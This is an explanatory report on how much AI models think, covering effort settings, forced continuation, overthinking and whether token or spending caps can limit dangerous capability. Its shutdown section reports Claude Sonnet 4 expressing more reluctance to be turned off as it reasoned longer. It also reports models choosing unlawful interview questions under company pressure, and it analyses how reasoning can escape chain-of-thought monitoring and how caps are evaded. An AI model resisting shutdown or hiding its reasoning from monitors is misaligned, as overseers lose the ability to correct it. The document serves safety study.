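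The stronger models also adjusted their thinking more to the difficulty of the puzzle. GPT-6 Astra used 2.3 times as many thinking tokens on the hardest quarter of the puzzles as on the easiest, while Sonnet 5.5 used almost the same number on both. Ding and colleagues conclude that stronger models succeed by directing their thinking to where it is needed. That may explain some of the differences between models, but Sonnet 5.5 spread its thinking evenly at medium effort and still gained more than any other model from a higher effort setting.

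The benefit also depends on the task. *GIM* (2026) scores models on a log-odds scale, using tasks that combine several mental skills. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.92 between low and high effort. On the simplest reading, that would raise a 50% chance of solving a task to a little over 70%. Averaged across models, going from low to medium effort helped most with spatial and intuitive tasks, which gained 0.42. Going from medium to high added only 0.12 to 0.13 on those tasks, but 0.26 on logical reasoning.

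On some simple tasks, thinking makes no difference or makes results worse. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on the individual characters of a text. Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off than on when the prompt contained one worked example. On four tasks that Gemma4-31B had nearly mastered, its results were the same with thinking on or off.

### Forcing a model to continue

The most direct way to lengthen reasoning is forced continuation, a form of budget forcing. When the model tries to end its reasoning, the software replaces the end marker with a word such as "Wait", and the model continues as it would after expressing a doubt.

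By this point the model has usually reached an answer, so the extra reasoning can repair it, break it or leave it alone. Suppose a share $p$ of the model's answers are right. If further reasoning repairs a wrong answer with probability $r$ and breaks a right one with probability $b$, accuracy changes by

$$(1-p)\,r-p\,b$$

Continuing therefore helps only if $r/b$ is greater than $p/(1-p)$. When half the answers are right, repairs only have to be more likely than breaks. When 90% are right, repairs have to be more than nine times as likely, so forced continuation is unlikely to help on easy problems.

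The extra text often changes nothing. Adding "Wait" gives the model no new information about the problem, and a model that has no new approach to try may recheck the same steps, restate its answer or get stuck in a loop. When Zavidnyi and colleagues made their model continue, for example, it solved no more AIME problems than it did without the extra text.

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used both forms of budget forcing to keep the reasoning of two older open-weight models to set lengths on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025.

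| Thinking tokens | DeepSeek-R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

The table gives good evidence that the gains shrink, but only weak evidence for the decline at the end. One problem out of 60 is worth 1.7 percentage points, so R1's drop of 0.9 points is less than one problem, and s1's drop is about one. Zhou and colleagues also report that, from 12,000 tokens onwards, R1 changed 24 wrong answers to right and 79 right answers to wrong, a net loss of 55 right answers. That doesn't fit with a drop of 0.9 points on 60 problems, so at least one of these sets of figures must be wrong or measure something else.

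Their examples are more useful. They read 80 cases in which a right answer had become wrong. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered its right answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried another method and got a wrong answer, and in the remaining 10 the text had deteriorated. On one counting problem, the model had the correct answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. It then double-checked, concluded it had overcounted, and ended with 198.

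On MATH-500, accuracy on the easiest problems peaked at around 1,500 tokens, while accuracy on the hardest kept improving up to about 8,000. The formula predicts this pattern because a model soon gets most easy problems right and then has few errors left to correct.

Models can also lose a right answer without being forced to think longer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) cut the traces of several image-reasoning models at every line break and made the model answer from each partial trace. The paper defines harmful overthinking as cases where a partial trace gives the right answer but the full trace gives a wrong one. On MMStar, a set of questions about images, VL-Rethinker got 63.0% right with its full traces and lost a right answer through harmful overthinking on another 13.7%. Stopping every trace at its first right answer would therefore have raised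 the score to 76.7%.

No deployer could use that rule, because it requires knowing the right answer in advance. It also counts lucky guesses as successes. A program that guessed at random among four options at ten different points would be right at least once 94% of the time. Real models change their answers much less often than that, but some of the 13.7% are probably lucky guesses. Caldarella and colleagues point out that harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), even though lucky guesses are less likely on free-form questions. This suggests that luck isn't the main cause. They also tried early stopping, which a deployer could use. It cut redundant reasoning by up to half but did not reduce harmful overthinking.

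### Tasks that longer reasoning made worse

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, an effect known as inverse scaling. The researchers told models that they had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant code or statements about probability, and asked how many fruits they had, which was always two.

Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on problems with mathematical distractions and to about 80% on problems with code distractions. OpenAI's o3 stayed stable with the mathematical distractions and improved with the code. In the reasoning traces that led to wrong answers, models often considered the simple answer but then returned to the irrelevant details.

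A question that resembled a familiar puzzle could also mislead the models. One question imitated the birthday paradox, a puzzle about the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but asked how many rooms there were. The models recognised the paradox and tried to solve it instead.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours predicted the real grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Adding examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

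Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length by requesting different budgets. They also sampled five responses to the same question without mentioning a budget and ranked them by length. On logic-grid puzzles, accuracy clearly fell with length in the ranked responses, but requested budgets gave mixed results. The researchers suggest that models are worse at managing their own reasoning than at working to a stated budget. However, the ranking is weaker evidence, because trouble with the puzzle may have caused the extra length. A model that runs into a contradiction will probably write more and also fail more often.

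They designed these tasks to make longer reasoning fail, and found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests such as GSM8K. The models they tested are also old. The 2026 studies described here use different tasks, so they cannot show whether newer models would still get the fruit question wrong.

Newer models can persist with an early mistake. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 293 failed puzzle attempts by Kimi K3 and two Qwen3.8 models, and one of the researchers agreed with its labels in 92% of a sample. In 68% of the attempts, the decisive mistake appeared within the first two steps. The models questioned this mistake at least once in 89.4% of attempts but abandoned it in only 7.5%. In 58 attempts, the reasoning reached all or most of the correct solution, but in 36 of these the model returned to its original mistake.

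Among the longest quarter of traces, 85% contained an invented detail about the screen, compared with 58% of the shortest quarter. This doesn't prove that length caused the inventions, because longer traces have more room for them and the sample includes only failures. But it helps explain why more reasoning may not correct an attempt that began with a misread screen.

### When an agent runs out of steps

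Agents act as well as think, and deployers often limit the number of actions. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supplied false or outdated information. For example, one agent might report that a software update had succeeded while a monitoring screen showed that it had failed. To pass, an agent had to find the truth, fix the problem and complete the handover, usually within 20 steps. Ten models did the tasks at three effort levels.

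| Tasks passed | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5% | 25.3% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.3% | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.8% | 17.0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.8% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.7% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.5% | 17.7% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.5% | 21.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.5% | 20.2% | 18.5% |
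| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | 9.8% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.5% | 3.2% | 3.0% |

Between low and high effort, six models gained 1.5 to 7.0 points, three changed by no more than 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 10.5. The standard errors are as high as 1.8 points, so the smaller gains may be noise, though Sonnet 5's gain of 7.0 points almost certainly isn't.

Nearly all of Gemini 3.5 Flash's loss came between low and medium effort. At high effort, it used all 20 of its steps on 89.2% of tasks, compared with 0.5% for Opus 5. Lai and colleagues attribute this to repetitive loops, which left too few steps for useful actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash also cost \$39.54 per solved task at high effort, compared with \$0.72 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

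A tight limit on steps can make a model look less capable than it is. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 12.8% of tasks when limited to 20 steps and 29.2% when limited to 40. An overseer who raises an agent's effort should therefore check how often it runs out of steps, and whether it was looping or making progress when it ran out.

### Obeying the law under pressure

Right answers are only part of what an overseer wants from a model. United States law restricts what employers can ask job applicants, and Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026), in *HireWatch*, tested whether models respect those rules. They asked each model to choose 25 interview questions from a bank of 200, of which 50 were unlawful, such as "Do you have a heart condition?" Nine licensed attorneys audited the bank. The measure is the illegal selection rate:

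$$\text{ISR}=\frac{\text{unlawful questions selected}}{\text{all questions selected}}$$

Picking at random would give 25%.

Some prompts contained only a job description. Others added a manager's memo asking the interviewer to look into the applicant's home life and health, or a company policy listing personal areas that every interview had to cover. Nghiem and colleagues tested 18 models in the main experiment. For three of them, they also compared thinking turned off, low effort and high effort, running 100 trials for each combination.

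| Model and pressure | Thinking off | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, manager's memo | 51.1% | 35.5% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, company policy | 63.4% | 80.0% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, manager's memo | 8.4% | 12.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, company policy | 20.0% | 35.1% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, manager's memo | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, company policy | 14.5% | 17.3% | 22.8% |

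With only the job description, every model's rate of choosing unlawful questions stayed near 2% or below at every setting. Under the company policy, turning on thinking at low effort made Gemini and Qwen choose many more unlawful questions, and both increases are very unlikely to be due to chance. Reasoning may have made them better at following the policy, which asked for those questions.

High effort was no worse than low for either model. The Qwen result is weak evidence, because its reasoning was only 11% longer at high effort. Gemini's reasoning roughly doubled in length, and its rate fell from 80.0% to 71.4%, still above the rate with thinking off. With the manager's memo, Gemini's average was lower with thinking on, but the change was inconsistent across trials and could be chance (p = 0.35).

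Sonnet 4.6's rate under the company policy rose at each step. The change from off to low was not statistically significant (p = 0.39), and that test does not cover the larger difference between off and high. When the researchers turned Sonnet's thinking on, they also had to raise the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, so thinking may not have caused the rise.

Sonnet's illegal selection rates may not measure lawbreaking. In the main experiment, with thinking off and no reminder about the law, 675 of its 700 responses listed exactly 25 questions, and those 675 had an illegal selection rate of 0.10%. The average for all 700 was 2.47%, so the other 25 responses must have averaged about 66%. A model that almost never picks an unlawful question would be unlikely to fill a few lists with them. Some of those 25 responses may have named unlawful questions to object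 to them, and the scoring software would have counted these as selections. Under the company policy, the share of Sonnet's responses with exactly 25 questions fell from 78% to 70% when thinking was on, so part of the apparent rise in violations could come from more responses objecting to unlawful questions.

A reminder about the law had a much clearer effect than thinking did. In the main experiment, an instruction that named the relevant laws lowered the median model's rate under the company policy by 10.6 points. Averaged over all forms of pressure from managers and company rules, the instruction reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate from 36.9% to 1.2%. It also reduced the rate among HR professionals facing the company policy from 11.6% to 1.9%. Both the people and the models could apparently tell which questions were unlawful, but did not always use that knowledge without a reminder.

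### Trusting a source that cannot be right

Pradhan and Goley found a similar gap in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), between what models can check and what they do check. In one of their scenarios, an analyst says that a company keeps 75% of its customers, based on 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. An interval that narrow is impossible with so few accounts. The correct margin is about

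$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times 0.25}{2400}}\approx 1.7\text{ percentage points}$$

on either side. When the researchers asked six models to review this claim by itself, each identified the error in at least 95% of its reviews.

They then put the claim into a workplace conversation in which other sources gave different figures, and asked the model for its own estimate. They measured the analyst's influence as

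$$\frac{\text{model's answer}-\text{others' average}}{\text{analyst's figure}-\text{others' average}}$$

The score is 0 if the model gives the others' average and 1 if it gives the analyst's figure. If the others average 50% and the analyst says 75%, a model that answers 70% scores 0.8.

The analyst influenced the models almost as much with impossible statistics as with valid ones. Pradhan and Goley tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, and report that the influence scores for the two kinds of statistics differed by no more than 0.03 for any model in either mode. Their baseline figures for a separate test of prompts show a larger gap for Sonnet 4.5, with 0.64 for impossible statistics and 0.72 for valid ones, so that model may have discounted the impossible statistics slightly.

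Models sometimes noticed the problem in their traces. Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 29% of its traces for this scenario, but in about half of those it endorsed the analyst anyway. Telling the models exactly which statistical checks to make didn't solve the problem. Some models then trusted the impossible statistics less, but they also trusted valid ones less. The experiment compared thinking on with thinking off and did not vary how long the models thought. Still, more time to notice errors is unlikely to help much if a model notices an error and then relies on the figure anyway.

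### What models say about being shut down

Gema and colleagues also tested how reasoning length affects models' answers to 15 sets of safety questions. In one set, they asked models how they would feel about developers turning them off, for example to replace them with a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of answers in which it accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. That share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at about 71% to 72% for DeepSeek R1.

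Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference, but with long reasoning it more often expressed reluctance while questioning whether that reluctance was real. These were multiple-choice answers to hypothetical questions, so they don't show what the model would do if someone tried to turn it off. The researchers focused on this set of questions because its trends were clear, while results on most of the other sets were flat or noisy. On some questions about accepting correction, several models gave less desirable answers with reasoning on than off, but reasoning for longer made little further difference.

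The effects of effort also varied by model in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026). The study ran 285 prompts at different effort levels to measure how often models put protecting a particular subject ahead of comparing the physical consequences of each choice. Higher effort made this less common in several models, but there was no consistent trend across all of them.

### Choosing whether to extend or shorten reasoning

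An overseer has good reason to extend a model's reasoning if the model gets more of the overseer's own tasks right at a higher setting. The test should count the tasks that succeeded at only one of the two settings, because the average hides tasks that the model got wrong because it reasoned longer. Suppose that, out of 200 tasks, 18 succeed only at the higher setting and 6 only at the lower one. Accuracy has risen by 6 points, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time. The model must not be able to look up the answers during the test, since agents are more likely to do so at high effort.

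Raising the effort setting is usually better than forced continuation for getting this extra reasoning. Developers train models to use effort settings, whereas forced continuation pushes a model past the point where it would have stopped.

Shortening the reasoning makes sense when a longer setting introduces as many errors as it corrects, or when the model gets stuck in loops. Simple questions surrounded by irrelevant material are also worth testing at a lower setting. This often saves money without reducing accuracy, but the overseer should keep more reasoning available for harder tasks.

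If the model has the knowledge it needs but doesn't apply it, changing how long it thinks is probably the wrong fix. A reminder of the law greatly reduced unlawful questions in *HireWatch*, and examples of real grades improved the predictions of models that had focused on the wrong habits. To catch impossible statistics, the overseer could have separate software check the figures before the model sees them.

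The overseer should test the model's conduct at whichever setting gives the best accuracy. A company that tested Qwen3-235B with thinking off and then turned thinking on could see the share of unlawful interview questions rise from 20% to 35% under the same company policy.

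## Does a limit on deliberation limit what a model can do?

Longer thinking often makes a model more capable, so an overseer might hope to make a model safer by keeping its thinking short. That hope depends on five premises:

1. The most dangerous tasks need long reasoning.
2. A model has to write that reasoning down.
3. The overseer can limit how much the model writes.
4. The limit covers the whole task.
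5. The limit keeps its effect as models improve.

If all five premises are true, a cap on written reasoning prevents a model from doing the most dangerous tasks. If any premise is false, the model may be able to do those tasks under the cap. The first two premises follow an argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, but the paper presents that argument as a reason to read a model's reasoning rather than to shorten it.

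### Do dangerous tasks need long reasoning?

The position paper's examples of severe harm include a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's control and a model sabotaging the work people give it. Both involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, which seem hard without much reasoning. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives two signs that a task will benefit from more thinking: people need methodical reasoning to do it, and it usually takes them a long time. Ord adds that thinking helps most when someone can check the result objectively. Breaking into a computer network fits this description well, since an attacker can tell whether an attempt worked.

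AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which models had to take over a simulated company network without human help. The two Astra models succeeded in every completed run, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions favoured the model, because AISI had switched off its safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave it a head start. The model presumably spent some of those five hours waiting for tools, but the task was clearly long.

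Thinking can also partly replace training, which gives regulators a reason to care about it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, and it does not count the computation the model does in use. Ord suggests a rule of thumb in powers of ten:

$$\text{effective training}=\text{actual training}+0.7\times\text{extra computation in use}$$

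A model trained with $10^{24}$ operations is below the threshold. If it then gets 10,000 ($10^4$) times the usual computation in use, the rule gives an exponent of $24+0.7\times 4=26.8$. The model would perform roughly like one trained with $10^{27}$ operations, an increase that a cap on thinking could prevent.

Under the same rule, a cap that cut thinking tenfold might set a model back about as far as a fivefold cut in training, because $10^{0.7}\approx 5$. Ord cites an estimate that training computation grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, so the cap would undo about one year of that growth. The rule is rough because it averages over tasks that gain a lot from thinking and tasks that gain nothing, and because many techniques stop producing better results long before they use 10,000 times the computation.

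Some harmful acts need almost no reasoning. An agent with access to a company's payment system can send money to the wrong account in one short command. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* acknowledges this and predicts that such acts will become more common as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work. In *HireWatch*, Qwen3-235B needed no thinking to choose unlawful interview questions. A limit on thinking therefore can't be the only safeguard. An overseer can reasonably use it against harms that take skill and rely on access restrictions for the rest.

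### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. To produce a token, the model sends information up through the stack once. Each layer can also use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. Information never moves back down, so a result from a high layer can reach a low one only if the model writes a token, which then enters the bottom of the stack on the next pass.

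This restricts calculations in which every step needs the result of the one before. Suppose each layer can do one such step. A model with $L$ layers can do $L$ steps before it writes anything. Each written token lets it take a result back to the bottom and go up through the layers again, so with $n$ written tokens it can do at most

$$L\,(n+1)$$

steps in sequence. With 60 layers, a calculation of 6,000 steps needs at least 99 written tokens. A longer prompt doesn't remove this restriction, because the model reads the whole prompt through the same 60 layers. It can do many things side by side within those layers, but it can't make the sequence longer.

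*Chain of Thought Monitorability* concludes that transformers must use written text as working memory for sufficiently hard tasks, and that people can understand this text by default. The architecture supports only the first claim, while the second depends on training, since a model that learned from human writing tends to use words as people do.

The paper states several limits to its argument. A model could give its tokens meanings that people can't decode. It could write down only the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part inside the network. Models also write out some reasoning they could do silently, and they may stop. New designs, such as Coconut, can also pass internal values back to lower layers without producing text.

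The argument also has no numerical threshold for "sufficiently difficult", and the difficulty at which models need to reason in text seems to be rising. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that this was unintended (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that better text prediction in the base model and certain changes to the architecture both improve silent reasoning. The first is hard to avoid, because developers train base models to predict text better.

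Defenders of a limit can reply that tokens can be counted even if nobody can read them, so a cap still restricts how often the model can start again from its first layer.

However, this ceiling is very high. At 4,000 tokens, the 60-layer model in the example could in principle do about 240,000 sequential steps. Real models use their tokens much less efficiently, so an overseer can't use the formula to decide where to set the limit. The formula shows that some calculations are impossible below a certain length, but overseers can find out whether a particular dangerous task is one of them only by testing.

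### Who can enforce the limit

A deployer with a working counter can cap the tokens in each call, but requesting a limit may have no effect, as in the robot sessions with Claude Opus 5.

Even an enforced limit depends on the deployer's cooperation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use, including token counts and rate limits. It rates each on whether it would work against people with low, medium or high resources in different positions, such as user or deployer. The table shows how many of the twenty are adequate for four combinations of resources and position.

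| Who wants to get round the controls | Adequate mechanisms, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| User with low resources | 13 |
| User with medium resources | 6 |
| User with high resources | 3 |
| Deployer with the resources of a state | 0 |

Rate limiting is one of only three mechanisms that Ansari considers at least partly effective against the state-level deployer. The ratings in the table are judgements, not test results. A second person rated how ready seven of the mechanisms are to use and gave five of them the same rating as Ansari, but did not check the ratings in the table. The pattern is still plausible, because a deployer who controls the software can remove the counter.

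Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware is in the same position. Ord points out that if a model is dangerous only when it thinks for a very long time, whoever downloads or steals it still has to pay for the computation. That cost is a partial safeguard whatever the original developer does, but it restricts wealthy attackers least and shrinks as computation gets cheaper.

### From one call to a whole task

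A limit on each call can still allow an agent a large total. Suppose a deployer caps the reasoning in each call at 4,000 tokens and an agent makes 50 calls:

$$4{,}000\times 50=200{,}000\text{ tokens}$$

A call limit restricts how long the model can reason without a break, so it blocks any part of a dangerous task that needs more than 4,000 tokens and can't be divided. But an agent can often divide its reasoning by saving notes at the end of one call and reading them at the start of the next. The notes then serve as working memory, as the trace does within a call. If the agent spends 500 tokens of each call on notes, it still has $3{,}500\times 50=175{,}000$ tokens for new reasoning. It may lose details it leaves out of the notes, so the limit makes long reasoning less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

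Cyberattacks seem fairly easy to divide into smaller tasks. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) tested agents on two simulated intrusions, which experts had split into nine and ten tasks. The researchers used 45,000 tokens as a reference length for each call. They note that cutting off a call can delay one action or one attempt to recover from an error, but doesn't mean the whole run has used up its budget. They didn't test the budget's effect separately, so the study can't show how low a call limit would have to be to stop these agents.

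Lowering the limit on each call until the total is small enough soon makes the model useless. To keep 50 calls within 20,000 tokens, the deployer would have to cap each one at 400. In Verma's runs, caps of that size left many simple arithmetic questions unanswered. A limit on the total works better, and an overseer can apply it to a task, an account or a spending period. The limits below are invented, and the last one assumes a price of \$10 per million tokens.

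| Limit | What it still allows |
|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens per call | 200,000 tokens over 50 calls |
| 20,000 tokens per task | 200,000 tokens if the user splits the job into ten tasks |
| 100,000 tokens per account per day | 200,000 tokens from two accounts, or from one account over two days |
| \$100 per month | 10 million tokens, enough for 50 jobs of 200,000 tokens |

A limit per task fits the safety argument best, because the danger lies in finishing a task. But software can't reliably tell where a task begins and ends, and if the deployer lets users define their own tasks, they can avoid the limit by starting a new one. A limit per account doesn't have this weakness, but one person may open several accounts or use several providers.

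Providers already have most of the tools for these wider limits. Ansari finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all report token use for each request and can cap how fast an organisation, a user or an access key sends requests. Anthropic also lets customers set a spending limit for each workspace. Its May 2026 documentation lists limits of 50 requests a minute for the lowest paid tier and 4,000 for the highest standard tier.

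The request limit alone would therefore allow a customer on the lowest tier to make all 50 calls in one minute. That tier also caps input at 30,000 tokens a minute, which would slow an agent that rereads a long history on every call without preventing it from finishing the task. Providers use these limits for billing, sharing capacity and preventing abuse, so there is no reason to expect them to stop one long piece of reasoning.

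Account limits are more useful when the provider also checks who its customers are. Someone who spreads a job over ten accounts then has to pass ten checks and leaves ten sets of records, which an investigator might connect. This makes evasion more expensive for an ordinary user, but a well-funded group can probably afford it.

A spending limit covers the most, since it can include calls, answers and tool use. But dangerous work may not cost more than ordinary work. Thesis9 estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run cost about \$50 in computing, which is not the same as a price to customers. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort cost an average of \$1.24 on software repairs that it could solve at every effort level. Forty such repairs would cost about as much as the attack, so any monthly limit low enough to rule out an attack at that cost would also rule out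 a modest amount of legitimate programming.

### What falling costs do to a fixed limit

Even a limit that works today may soon stop working. The research group Epoch AI tracks the "price of thought", the lowest cost at which any model reaches a given benchmark score. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this price falls about 13-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 at 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents per question. At that price, a 30-cent limit would cover more than 700 questions instead of one.

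The rate at which prices fall varies by task and level of performance. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) combines five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. The price of achieving a given score falls about 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

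Suppose a deployer limits each user to \$100 a month and never changes it. The table shows how much work \$100 would buy later, valued at today's prices, and how low the limit would have to be to allow no more work than it does today.

| Yearly fall in price | Work that \$100 buys after one year | Work that \$100 buys after two years | Limit needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7-fold | \$470 | \$2,209 | \$4.53 |
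| 13-fold | \$1,300 | \$16,900 | \$0.59 |

Now suppose a dangerous task costs $P$ today and the limit is $L$. At the 13-fold rate, the task comes within the limit after

$$t=\frac{\ln(P/L)}{\ln 13}\text{ years}$$

A task that costs \$5,000 would come within a \$100 limit in about 1.5 years at the 13-fold rate, or about 2.5 years at the 4.7-fold rate. A stricter limit doesn't delay this for long. Cutting the limit to \$10 would affect every user immediately, but at the 13-fold rate it would keep the task out of reach for only another 11 months.

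Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice and that readers shouldn't treat the figures as exact. Long agent tasks may follow a slower trend than exam questions, because an agent also has to run tools and recover from mistakes. But capability can arrive more suddenly than a price trend suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over AISI's network, so an overseer could not have used its runs to estimate the cost of success or to predict that the next models would succeed every time.

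A token limit probably loses its effect more slowly than a spending limit, because a fall in token prices raises the number of tokens a model can use only under a spending limit. But a token limit still weakens as models achieve more with each token. For example, GPT-6 Astra used so few reasoning tokens on Ding and colleagues' puzzles that a limit of 4,000 would rarely have affected it.

Using the same model helps keep a limit's effect stable. If a hospital runs one approved model for five years, the model doesn't gain new abilities when the hospital pays less for computation. The effect still isn't completely stable, because better agent software can get more out of an old model. Keeping the old model also doesn't restrict people who can switch to a newer one elsewhere.

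Otherwise, the overseer has to lower the limit as models improve. Ansari similarly concludes that a computation threshold set to detect dangerous use of today's models will miss dangerous use of future ones. Whoever revises the limit needs to know how much thinking the dangerous task takes on each new model, and can learn this only by testing the model without the limit.

### Short traces and readable reasoning

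A tight limit also creates a safety risk, because it leaves a monitor less text to examine. If a model would have written out a harmful plan after 3,000 tokens but the trace ends at 500, the monitor won't see the plan there. The model may still form the same plan in a later call or without writing it down.

How much the monitor loses depends on how the overseer shortens the trace. A limiter in the serving software cuts off the end of the trace but leaves the beginning as the model would have written it, while training for brevity can change the whole trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that a length penalty might lead a model to skip important reasoning steps, and that training the trace directly, for example to be shorter, could make it a less faithful account of how the model reached its decision.

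A longer trace isn't always easier to monitor, though. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers changed the maximum response length while training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics. They suggest that longer training responses can encourage diffuse or repetitive reasoning, which is harder to monitor. This evidence comes from one small model, but other researchers have also found loops and restatements in long traces. Shortening a trace could help a monitor, but only if it removes repetition rather than reasoning steps.

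The same study found that models were easier to monitor on easier tasks. Monitorability fell as logic puzzles got larger, and it was lower on GPQA than on easier science questions. The argument for limiting thinking assumes that the most dangerous tasks are hard. If so, overseers would probably find models harder to monitor on those tasks too.

A monitor can partly make up for a short trace by looking at other evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, its outputs and anything else available. The commands an agent runs often reveal what it is doing, but they are less useful for revealing why or for giving a warning before it acts. For a task with serious consequences, an overseer may do better to allow a long trace and have a monitor read it before approving each important action.

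Developers who shorten traces should also measure how this affects monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* asked developers to publish such measurements. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that under the EU's code of practice, developers file them with the EU's AI Office.

### Legitimate work and misleading tests

Mathematics and programming, which many people use models for, are among the tasks that gain most from long thinking. A limit on deliberation restricts them as much as it restricts an attack that needs the same amount of reasoning. It may also hurt the people trying to prevent attacks, because a security engineer who asks a model to find a flaw in order to repair it needs much of the same reasoning as someone who wants to exploit it.

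The overseer could reduce this loss by giving higher limits to customers who pass stricter checks. Providers already give established customers higher rate limits, but they base these largely on how much a customer has paid. Ord notes that users with more money can increasingly buy better answers by paying for more computation. A safety limit that rises with spending alone would give the best-funded attackers the most capable service.

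Tight limits can also make capability tests misleading. A developer who tests a model with a limit of 20,000 tokens per task and sees no successful attacks might conclude that the model can't carry them out, but a user who assembles 200,000 tokens from several calls may get a different result. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for instance, passed more than twice as many of Lai and colleagues' computer tasks when it could take 40 steps instead of 20.

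A safety test should therefore give the model at least as much computation as a determined user could obtain. As with ordinary benchmarks, testers can raise the limit until the success rate levels off. An average over all runs better predicts what a customer will usually get, but it could hide the few that come close to completing an attack, so testers should also examine the best runs. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* selects its strongest runs to find the obstacles that remain even in those.

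A success rate that has leveled off can still rise. Ord observes that many methods reach a plateau where more computation stops helping, but that researchers keep finding ways past it. A result obtained with last year's agent software may underestimate what the same model can do with this year's.

### A spending control is not a safety guarantee

An overseer who controls spending can tolerate occasional failures. If 99 calls cost \$1 each and one costs \$10, the total is \$109 instead of \$100. The overseer can check the bill and adjust the setting for the next month.

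A safety guarantee has to cover the worst case, because one successful attack may be enough to cause serious harm. Suppose a limit reduces an agent's chance of completing an attack from 50% to 1% per attempt. That is a large improvement, and a small test might record no successes at all. But if an attacker can make 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

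With 20 attempts, it is about 18%. The number of attempts therefore matters as much as the amount of thinking in each, which is another reason to limit accounts as well as calls. Real attempts may not be independent, since a model can fail for the same reason every time or learn from its failures.

To rely on a limit for safety, an overseer would have to show that the model fails at the dangerous task even with all the thinking a user could accumulate over many attempts under that limit. The overseer would also have to repeat the test for each new model and each major improvement in agent software. None of the published tests of thinking limits described here comes close to that standard.

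Most overseers will get more protection by restricting what the model can do with its conclusions. They can withhold passwords, keep the agent in an isolated environment and require a person to approve payments or changes to important systems. These restrictions can also fail, since an agent that can break into a secure network might also break out of an isolated environment. A limit on how fast it can make calls would then help by giving the people watching more time to stop it.
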